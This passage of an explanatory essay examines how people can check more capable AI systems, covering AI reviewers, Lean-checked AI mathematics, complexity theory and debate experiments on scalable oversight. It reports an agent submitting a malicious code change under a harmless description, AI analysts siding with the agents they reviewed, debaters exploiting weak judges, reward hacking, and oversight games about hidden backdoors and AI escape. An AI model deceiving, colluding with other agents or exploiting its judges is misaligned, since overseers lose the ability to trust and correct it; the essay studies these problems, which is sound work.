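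*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers* (2026) helps to explain the damage. It reports that language models tend to criticise correct code too much, and that more elaborate instructions can make this worse. Telling reviewers to assume that the code is wrong, as Sumner did, could easily have the same effect. The Bun project had some protection because the agents' corrections also had to pass the tests, but a company that lets AI reviewers change its code without good tests has none.

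AI reviewers also resemble one another when they review scientific papers, which have no test suite. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers and 5.1% for a human and an AI. A second AI reviewer therefore tends to add less new criticism than a second person would, but a panel of people can gain a good deal from adding one AI reviewer. Of the criticisms that only AI reviewers made, 81.8% were correct.

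The AI conference AAAI tried out AI reviews for its 2026 meeting. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey in which 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful, but 49.4% thought the reviews had missed points that a human reviewer would probably have caught.

All of these studies measure honest mistakes. When the work under review may be deceptive, an AI reviewer could also share the author's outlook. METR's AI analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found no case of the analysts misleading it on purpose, but could not rule this out. It did find that they often accepted the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about.

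In one case, an agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-looking description. The analyst that wrote up the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. When METR asked a second analyst to look again, it replied that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because the other agents on the message board had approved it.

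## Checking results few people can follow: AI-written mathematics

Mathematicians can check a proof with a proof assistant, a program that tests every step against fixed rules and, unlike METR's AI analysts, has no point of view. They came to depend on these programs in the autumn of 2026, when AI companies published proofs faster than experts could read them, including some that nobody claimed to understand fully.

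### From Navier–Stokes to 722 manuscripts

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow, and the problem asks whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a counterexample in which a smooth outside force stirs a fluid at rest into a shrinking vortex whose speed grows without limit in a finite time. About 10,000 agents took 88 hours to find the proof. The model GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate it into the language of Lean, a widely used proof assistant, and check it.

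The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages while working on the proof. At one minute each, reading them would take 45,000 hours, or more than 22 years of full-time work. Nobody needed to read them, because whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on how it was found. But according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*, the Clay institute called the problem only "apparently" solved and said that experts still had to examine the proof itself.

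On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, in 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an unreleased model that OpenAI had given about 4,000 problems, and that an average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The claims included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* noted at the time that mathematicians had not confirmed the best-known claims, and that reviewing such claims often takes months or years.

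About 42% of the main results had formal proofs in Lean, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). If each family has one main result, roughly 156 had a formal proof and 216 did not. OpenAI warned that some of the results without formal proofs could contain errors. Within a day it withdrew three manuscripts, because a wrong sign in one also invalidated a construction that the other two used. It revised another 14, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Those 17 are a little over 2% of the total, but the share with faults could be much higher, since experts had barely begun to read the rest.

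Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but also expects errors, possibly serious, among the proofs that Lean has not checked. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) adds that other manuscripts needed corrections for errors that had invalidated their conclusions. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands.

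### How Lean checks a proof

A Lean user writes a statement in a formal language, followed by a proof. A small part of Lean, the kernel, then checks that every step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier results by one of a fixed set of rules. This short example proves that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem sum_of_evens (m n : Nat)
    (hm : ∃ a, m = 2 * a) (hn : ∃ b, n = 2 * b) :
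    ∃ c, m + n = 2 * c := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

The first three lines state that, for whole numbers m and n, if there exists (∃) a number a with m = 2a and a number b with n = 2b, then some number c satisfies m + n = 2c. The last three lines are the proof, which takes a and b from the assumptions, sets c to a + b, and checks this choice by replacing m with 2a and n with 2b and using the rule that 2(a + b) = 2a + 2b. If the proof had set c to a × b instead, the two sides would not have matched and Lean would have rejected it.

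Most of Lean is tools that help people and AI systems write proofs. Faults in these tools matter much less than faults in the kernel, because the kernel must still check whatever they produce. The kernel is only some thousands of lines long, so experts can inspect it, and programmers have written independent versions to compare it with. Each of its rules is simple enough for Turing's clerk to apply with pencil and paper. A reader who trusts the kernel can therefore rely on a proof that is too long or too difficult for any person to follow.

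The largest test so far came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He produced the proof with Claude, and it is 17 million lines of Lean. By the next day, independent mathematicians had verified every step with several proof-checking programs, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Alpöge says he does not yet fully understand the parts Claude worked out.

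Until recently, formal proofs took so much work that few mathematicians wrote them. Cook's *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) quotes a 2005 estimate by the computer scientists Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook took about a working week. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results in a 249-page document, with formal proofs in Lean. At the 2005 rate, formalising the document would have taken one person nearly five years, even if research papers were as easy to formalise as textbooks. The Lean files let a reader check 12 formal statements instead of the 249 pages, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026).

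### The right proof of the wrong statement

Someone still has to read those 12 statements carefully. Lean would accept a proof that the sum of two even numbers is odd if the author had defined "odd" to mean "divisible by two". Real mistakes are harder to spot. For example, functions in Lean must give an answer for every input, so by convention Lean sets 1 divided by 0 equal to 0. In the whole numbers from zero upwards, it also sets 2 − 3 equal to 0. A formula can therefore have a different meaning in Lean than it does on paper.

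In November 2025 the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave an AI system called Aristotle the formal version of Problem 124 from a website that collects Paul Erdős's problems. Aristotle wrote a Lean proof within hours, and Alexeev announced that it had solved a problem open for nearly 30 years. The problem is whether, given a list of numbers such as 3, 4 and 7, every sufficiently large number is a sum of their powers, with each power used at most once. The formal version counted 1 as a power of each number, which makes the problem much easier. For example, with 3, 4 and 7, the number 6 can be written as 3 + 1 + 1 + 1, but it can't be written without the 1s.

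The conjecture that Erdős and three colleagues published in 1996 also covers the case without the 1s, and Aristotle's proof did not settle that case. The proof was correct, and it matched the problem as stated in a later paper, where Erdős had left out a condition. The mathematician Terence Tao pointed out that the version without that condition follows from a known result. Lean had therefore certified an answer to an easier question than the one people thought was open, and it took people who knew the problem's history to notice.

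A claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, from around the start of 2026, ran into similar trouble. Tomas Skrivan looked up the formal statement behind the claim and thought the statement was wrong. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2026), he pointed out that it used a real number to represent how long a solution lasts. Every real number is finite, but the prize problem asks whether smooth solutions last for ever.

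OpenAI's own Navier–Stokes proof has a different mismatch. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team found that the proof in the Lean files is not the one in the accompanying paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) says that Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and that OpenAI accepts its models may have found two distinct proofs. If he is right, the theorem has been proved, but the Lean check does not verify the paper's argument, which is the one mathematicians have been trying to follow.

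How hard it is to check a statement depends on the ideas in it. Lean's public mathematics library states the Riemann Hypothesis in a few lines, which mathematicians could inspect long before anyone had a proof. If Alpöge's file proves that statement, an expert should be able to confirm it quickly. Yet about a week after the release, nobody outside his team had reported confirming it, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026). The same article describes a stronger Navier–Stokes result, with no outside force, that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced on the same day. That result depends on a numerical certificate that the pair had not yet released.

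Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is much harder to state formally. On 26 October OpenAI claimed to have proved that the theory exists in a rigorous mathematical sense, which is half of another Millennium Prize Problem. Stating this in Lean requires a definition of a quantum field theory. OpenAI asked five physicists to assess the work, and they took about two weeks to satisfy themselves that the million lines of Lean matched the problem. They vouched for the result although, as Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports, they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof. Because they could use Lean to check the proof, they didn't have to follow every page, but they still needed considerable expertise to compare the formal statement with the problem.

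Proof assistants cannot determine whether a result is worth having. Mathematicians usually want a proof for the ideas in it, but Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript about one of the colleague's favourite problems. Before 2026, people normally had to follow an argument to be convinced by it, but now they can be almost certain that a theorem is true without learning anything else.

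### The abc conjecture

Mathematicians have already spent more than a decade arguing over one proof that no machine had checked. The abc conjecture concerns sums a + b = c in which the three numbers share no prime factor. Multiply together the different primes that divide them, counting each only once, and call the product R. Usually R is larger than c. For 3 + 5 = 8 the primes are 2, 3 and 5, so R is 30. Exceptions exist, such as 5 + 27 = 32, where R is also 30. The conjecture limits how extreme they can be. For every ε greater than 0, only finitely many sums satisfy

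c > R^(1 + ε)

In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki, a respected number theorist at Kyoto University, posted four papers that claimed to prove the abc conjecture. They ran to more than 500 pages and used a theory of his own that hardly anybody else knew. Several specialists studied it for years and became convinced, but many others gave up.

Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, two German number theorists, spent a week in Kyoto in March 2018 discussing the proof with Mochizuki. They concluded that it fails at one step, Corollary 3.12 of the third paper. That step compares several copies of the same mathematical objects. Scholze and Stix argued that once one keeps track of how the copies correspond, the crucial inequality becomes too weak to prove anything. They wrote that "small modifications will not rescue the proof strategy". Mochizuki replied that they had merged copies which his theory has to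 keep apart, and so had refuted a simplified theory of their own.

Neither side persuaded the other. A Kyoto journal published the papers in 2021. Mochizuki is its chief editor, but he had withdrawn from the decision. The American mathematician Kirti Joshi then proposed a way to repair the argument, but both Mochizuki and Scholze rejected it. In 2025 most number theorists outside Mochizuki's circle still regarded the conjecture as unproved. That year Mochizuki publicly supported translating the theory into Lean.

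The two sides lacked a procedure that both would accept for deciding whether one step follows from the previous ones. They had plenty of time, and a lack of ability can't explain the deadlock, since Scholze won a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, a few months after his trip to Kyoto.

In December 2020, Scholze asked Lean users to check a theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen, because he was not completely sure of the argument. A team led by Johan Commelin confirmed the part that worried him within six months and completed the whole proof in July 2022. The work was easier because Scholze was available to answer questions and wanted to know if he was wrong. In the abc dispute, a complete Lean proof of the right statement would vindicate Mochizuki. A failed attempt would settle less, since his supporters could say that the translators had misunderstood the theory.

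### Is checking easier than finding?

In the World Team's game against Kasparov, as in searches that use many attempts and one checker, people benefited because they could recognise a good answer more easily than they could find one. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, makes this idea precise. A problem might consist of 100 yes-or-no choices and a list of conditions such as "choice 3 is yes, or choice 17 is no, or choice 60 is yes". Anyone can check a proposed set of choices by going down the list. But there are 2^100 possible sets, about 10^30, and a computer that tried a billion a second could need 40 trillion years to go through them all.

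Computer scientists call this problem 3-SAT. It belongs to the class NP, which contains the yes-or-no questions where every correct "yes" has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The class P contains the questions that a computer can answer from scratch in polynomial time. Most experts believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that finding an answer is sometimes fundamentally harder than checking one, but nobody has proved it. Kurt Gödel raised the same issue about proofs in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, when he asked how quickly a machine could decide whether a statement has a proof of a given length.

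Many researchers also assumed the stronger Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the time needed to solve the hardest cases of 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of choices. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof, checked in Lean, that the hypothesis is false. Anthropic published a separate refutation within hours. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* points out that OpenAI's algorithm takes less than exponential time but more than polynomial time, so P and NP may still differ. According to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026), Stefan Szeider of the Vienna University of Technology told reporters that he expected the proof to survive, but that people had to confirm that the Lean statement matched the paper's claim. If the result stands, finding a solution is less difficult,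 relative to checking one, than most experts had assumed, though neither company's algorithm is practical.

Even if P and NP differ, that would not show that checking an answer is generally easier than finding one. The alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in 2022 that people draw this conclusion only because NP, by definition, contains problems whose answers are easy to check. Some tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will stop.

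A "yes" answer can also be easier to check than a "no". One set of choices that works proves that a 3-SAT problem has a solution. If there is no solution, nobody knows of a form of evidence that is always short enough to check quickly. Many oversight tasks resemble this harder case. For example, showing that a program is secure means ruling out every possible attack, while a single successful break-in shows that it is insecure.

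Proof assistants can sometimes do this for software. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed a machine-checked proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. The code was about 8,700 lines long and the proof took around 20 person-years. The proof rules out whole classes of programming error, but it assumes that the hardware and a few other components work as specified, so it doesn't cover attacks that exploit a flaw in the processor.

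A question such as "Is this plan safe?" has no comparable specification. Writing one would require listing the kinds of harm that count and describing how the world would respond to the plan. With an error in either, a proof could be valid but not apply to the real world. It is even harder to specify formally whether a goal is good, because people disagree about what makes a goal good. Yudkowsky's claim that people could not check an AI's plan to save them is about questions like these. The successes in mathematics do little to counter it, because mathematicians had already written down precisely what they wanted to know.

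People can still check some parts of a plan. If an AI system proposes a new drug, laboratories can test whether it binds to its target, and trials can test whether patients recover. But those tests take time, and some failures would be too harmful to risk in a trial. For judgements that nobody can test in advance, researchers have tried other methods, such as giving a judge two advisers who argue for opposite answers.

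### Where abler people would help

Smarter people would add little to checking proofs, because a computer can run the kernel on 17 million lines more reliably than a genius could read them. Faster computers will shorten the wait. A larger number of ordinary experts could help check the statements, because each statement in a collection like OpenAI's can have its own reader. Comparing a formal definition with the usual one takes training and patience, but only occasionally unusual insight.

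They could contribute much more by turning vague questions into precise ones whose answers can be checked. Before the 1930s, mathematicians talked about methods that a person could follow mechanically, but had no exact definition of one. Turing provided a definition by imagining a clerk at work, and students now use it to prove things about computers that nobody could previously have stated. If somebody found an equally good definition of part of what people mean by a safe AI system, thousands of less able people could use it with their proof assistants.

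A proof assistant can't check whether a proposed definition is a good one, but researchers can at least test it on cases where they already know the answer. For example, they would reject a definition of safety that classed an obviously dangerous system as safe. Finding such a counterexample is often easier than thinking of the definition, so one exceptional person could help many ordinary researchers without asking them to take much on trust.

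That would not work for questions that are hard to define, such as which goals an AI system should have. People with much better judgement might answer them better, and AI companies and governments would have good reason to consult them. But everyone else would have as much trouble checking their answers as checking an AI system's.

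## Judging an abler adviser: debate experiments

When people can't check an adviser's answer, they can ask a second adviser to attack it. Courts have long worked this way. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed a similar arrangement for AI, called debate. Two equally capable systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do decides which answer is right.

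### How an opponent could help

The proposal assumes that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. If an AI system falsely claims that a program has no security holes, an opponent who knows of a hole only has to point to the faulty line and explain how an attacker could exploit it. The judge can then concentrate on that line.

An opponent can also reduce how much of a long argument the judge has to check. If an argument has 1,024 steps and one is wrong, the opponent can say which half contains the mistake, then which half of that half, and so on. After ten choices, the judge has only one step to check. Irving and colleagues showed that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited time could settle any question in the class PSPACE, which includes all of NP and is thought by most experts to be larger.

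Real debaters don't play perfectly. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described arguments so long and tangled that an opponent who could tell the conclusion was wrong could not find the faulty step. The judge must also be able to understand the step in dispute. In the office example, a debate about report 612 would help only if an adviser could explain the error in a way the staff could follow. This is sometimes possible, since grandmasters often understood AlphaZero's moves once they had seen its calculations.

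Irving and colleagues proposed debate mainly as a way to train AI systems, with the judge's verdict as the reward. This training should make the systems more honest if honest arguments usually win, but it will make them better at fooling the judge if the judge is easy to fool. Most experiments so far have skipped the training and told existing language models to argue.

### A story the judge could not read

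In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) made the judge less knowledgeable than the debaters by hiding a text. Two copies of a language model read a science-fiction story and argued for three rounds, each defending a different answer to a question about it. The judge saw only their arguments. The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked the quotations that matched its text.

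The researchers compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. They assigned the adviser the wrong answer half the time.

| Judge | No adviser | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% correct | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

People misjudged debates most often because the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations, which happened in about two-thirds of the mistakes. With a single adviser, judges mostly went wrong because they couldn't get a misleading adviser to reveal the passages that would have refuted its answer.

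The researchers also made the advisers more persuasive, for example by generating up to 32 versions of an argument and keeping the most convincing. With language models as judges, more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, because the extra skill helped the side with the right answer more, while more persuasive single advisers led to less accurate verdicts. These results are good evidence for the assumption behind debate, at least where judges can trust the quotations. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations, the judges did worse, because a debater with the wrong answer could lie about the story more easily.

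### When nothing was hidden

A judge might have all the facts but not reason well enough to use them. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested gaps in both information and reasoning on nine sets of questions. Three sets relied on an article that the judge could not see. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and science, nothing was hidden from the judge. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued the cases, and the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro itself and three weaker language models.

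Debate gave better results than a single adviser on every set. But a single adviser who is wrong half the time is easy to beat, so comparing debate with the judge answering alone is more informative. When the article was hidden, every judge except the weakest did better with debate than alone.

On text questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, debate clearly helped only one of the four judges, GPT-3.5. It made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and the weakest judge did better alone. Gemini 1.5 Pro also did better alone, perhaps because the debaters ran on the same model and had little knowledge that it lacked.

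In practice, an AI adviser would usually argue for the answer it believed. When Kenton and colleagues studied such cases, judges were equally likely to trust a single adviser whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued against the adviser, judges noticed wrong answers much more often, though they also rejected more right ones. Debate could therefore be useful in training even where it doesn't raise overall accuracy, because a judge who believes every confident answer will reward the adviser's mistakes.

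### People judging newer models

Human judges bring their own beliefs to a debate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports an experiment in which people judged claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people online and chose scientific and technical subjects that most of them would not know well. One was mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. About half the participants started with a true general belief about their subject and half with a false one. Each participant picked one of two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and then chose again.

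In the main debate group, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be chance. But the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its gain may reflect an unlucky start. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, and 92 people who guessed would score at least 57.6% about one time in 11. The evidence is stronger when Carro and colleagues add the people who read a debate before discussing it in groups, since 61.3% of this larger sample answered correctly after reading.

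Debate had mixed results when language models were the judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that could be chance, and the accuracy of Gemma 3, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the gap between judge and debaters is moderate, because the judge learns nothing new if the gap is too small and can't follow the arguments if it is too large. Their human judges don't fit this pattern well, since they probably had the largest gap and still benefited.

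*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) used debate to decide which of a model's answers to reward. Carro and colleagues say the study found that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. They also cite two training experiments from 2026. In one, training with a weaker judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In the other, debate training reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted.

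### A 400-point gap

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) looked for a general rule for how an overseer's chance of success depends on how much more capable the other system is. They had language models play four games, and gave each model one Elo rating as an overseer and another as the system trying to defeat oversight. The usual Elo formula predicts the result from the difference between the overseer's rating and its opponent's.

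For general ability, they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They modelled the relation between a model's general rating, g, and its rating in a game, E, as

E = E₁, if g ≤ g₁

E = E₁ + α(g − g₁), if g₁ < g < g₂

E = E₂, if g ≥ g₂

A model with a general rating below g₁ is too weak to play properly, and extra ability no longer helps above g₂. Between the two, each point of general rating adds α points in the game. If α is 0.5 for overseers, 400 points of general rating add 200 points in the game, which would raise an even chance of success against the same opponent to about 76%.

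Engels and colleagues then used the fitted lines to estimate how often an overseer would succeed against a system with a general rating 400 points higher. They allowed oversight to proceed in stages, with a trusted model checking a slightly stronger one, which checks one stronger still. Every stage has to succeed, so two stages that each have an 80% chance both succeed only 64% of the time. The table gives their estimated success rates with the best number of stages.

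| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right one of two answers | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden harmful behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in an imagined scenario | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest figure, mainly because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time, while a player who acts at random almost never wins the other games. At this gap, a debate judge therefore does hardly better than chance.

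The effect of capability also differs between the games. In debate, more capable models were better judges but did not have higher ratings as debaters. In Backdoor Code, extra capability helped the attacker much more than the overseer, mostly because more capable attackers wrote more working backdoors, though these were no harder to detect.

All four figures are extrapolations for simplified games, and every player was a language model following instructions. The researchers acknowledge that Chatbot Arena is an imperfect measure of ability, because its ratings may partly reflect which answers people like.

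### A judge who can be talked round

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how easily AI can change people's minds. In the first of their four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than these debaters did.

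In a second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after about eight hours of practice with a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They still trailed it by 4.1 points. But when the researchers limited the AI to messages of about 50 words and replies that took about 90 seconds, it did no better than the coached debaters. Without these limits, it sent nearly 300 words at a time, almost instantly, and made about 37 factual claims per conversation instead of 12. Its advantage seems to have come from the speed and volume of its writing rather than a better choice of arguments.

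The listeners were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether listeners felt the persuader had lied or made things up. Most of the change in opinion disappeared within five to ten months, but that would not protect a judge who gives a verdict immediately.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested persuaders without opponents, not debate, and policy questions often have no answer that everyone would accept as right. Their setup most resembles a judge listening to a single adviser, and the results are discouraging for that arrangement. In a debate, an opponent could point out false claims, but two advisers writing at full speed might give the judge more than 70 claims to weigh.

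Limiting how much the advisers write, as Khan and colleagues and Carro and colleagues did, would remove the advantage of writing more, but an adviser as persuasive as a champion debater could still mislead judges. Judges would also need a way to check the most important claims, such as the marked quotations in the experiment with the hidden stories.

### More time, more judges or abler judges?

None of these experiments gave people different amounts of time to consider the same debate, but some varied the number of rounds. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three. With language models as judges, Khan and colleagues tried up to six rounds. The extra rounds did not help strong judges and made weak ones less accurate. But more rounds give a judge more to read as well as more time. Asking a language model to reason in writing before it answers is closer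 to giving it extra time, and Kenton and colleagues found that this either made no difference or made performance worse. The models tested were from 2024, and people may respond differently.

Khan and colleagues pooled the verdicts of up to six human judges on each question, which raised accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%. This roughly matches Condorcet's formula, by which three independent judges who are each right 88% of the time reach a correct majority 96% of the time. The most successful pooling methods gave more weight to confident judges.

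In Carro and colleagues' experiment, votes weighted by confidence were right 65.3% of the time. Discussing the debate afterwards did not improve people's accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

Copies of a language model gained much less from voting. Khan and colleagues found that taking three votes from the same model raised accuracy by four percentage points, and that further votes did not help. Carro and colleagues found no significant benefit from increasing a panel from three models to seven. When all the judges on a panel ran on the same model, those in the minority often gave up a correct answer to agree with the rest. But discussion helped seven-judge panels of different models, raising their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The judges on these panels were also told to imitate people with different personal backgrounds, so the benefit may not have come from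 the mix of models alone.

The evidence about more capable judges comes almost entirely from language models. When Khan and colleagues gave the same debates to three models, the most capable model judged them most accurately, however skilled the debaters were. Kenton and colleagues also found that accuracy roughly followed general capability. Nobody in these studies measured human judges' general ability and compared it with the accuracy of their verdicts. Khan and colleagues selected 21 of their 30 recruits, partly for the quality of their explanations, but did not report how the other nine would have done.

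With human judges, the only clear gain has come from adding more of them, because researchers have hardly tested the alternatives. With language models, using a better judge has helped more reliably than adding copies of the same judge. An employer choosing between one exceptional person and six competent ones would still need to know whether the six could follow the arguments and would make different mistakes.

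### Why the results don't convert into IQ points

We can't work out from these experiments how many Elo points one SD of human intelligence is worth to an overseer, because their Elo scale compares language models with one another, IQ compares people with one another, and no group of judges has a score on both. A more capable language model may also have more knowledge, a better memory and different training, and genetic enhancement would not change all of these in the same way.

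The value of extra ability also depends on what the judge lacks. A person with an IQ of 145 can't deduce what happens in a story they haven't read, though they might be better at noticing that a debater has avoided a question. On a difficult proof, the same person might see a mistake that others would miss even after someone pointed to it. A single conversion rate could not cover both cases. Any rate would also measure only the change in the judge, but the gap depends on the AI systems too, and they may improve while enhanced children are growing up.

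Researchers could measure the effect of human ability directly by giving people a reasoning test, having them judge the same debates under randomly assigned time limits, and comparing individual verdicts with those of panels. Finding enough very able judges would be the hard part. A random sample as large as Carro and colleagues' would probably contain at most one person with an IQ above 145, and there is nobody to recruit at the 7 SD level that Benson-Tilsen wants.
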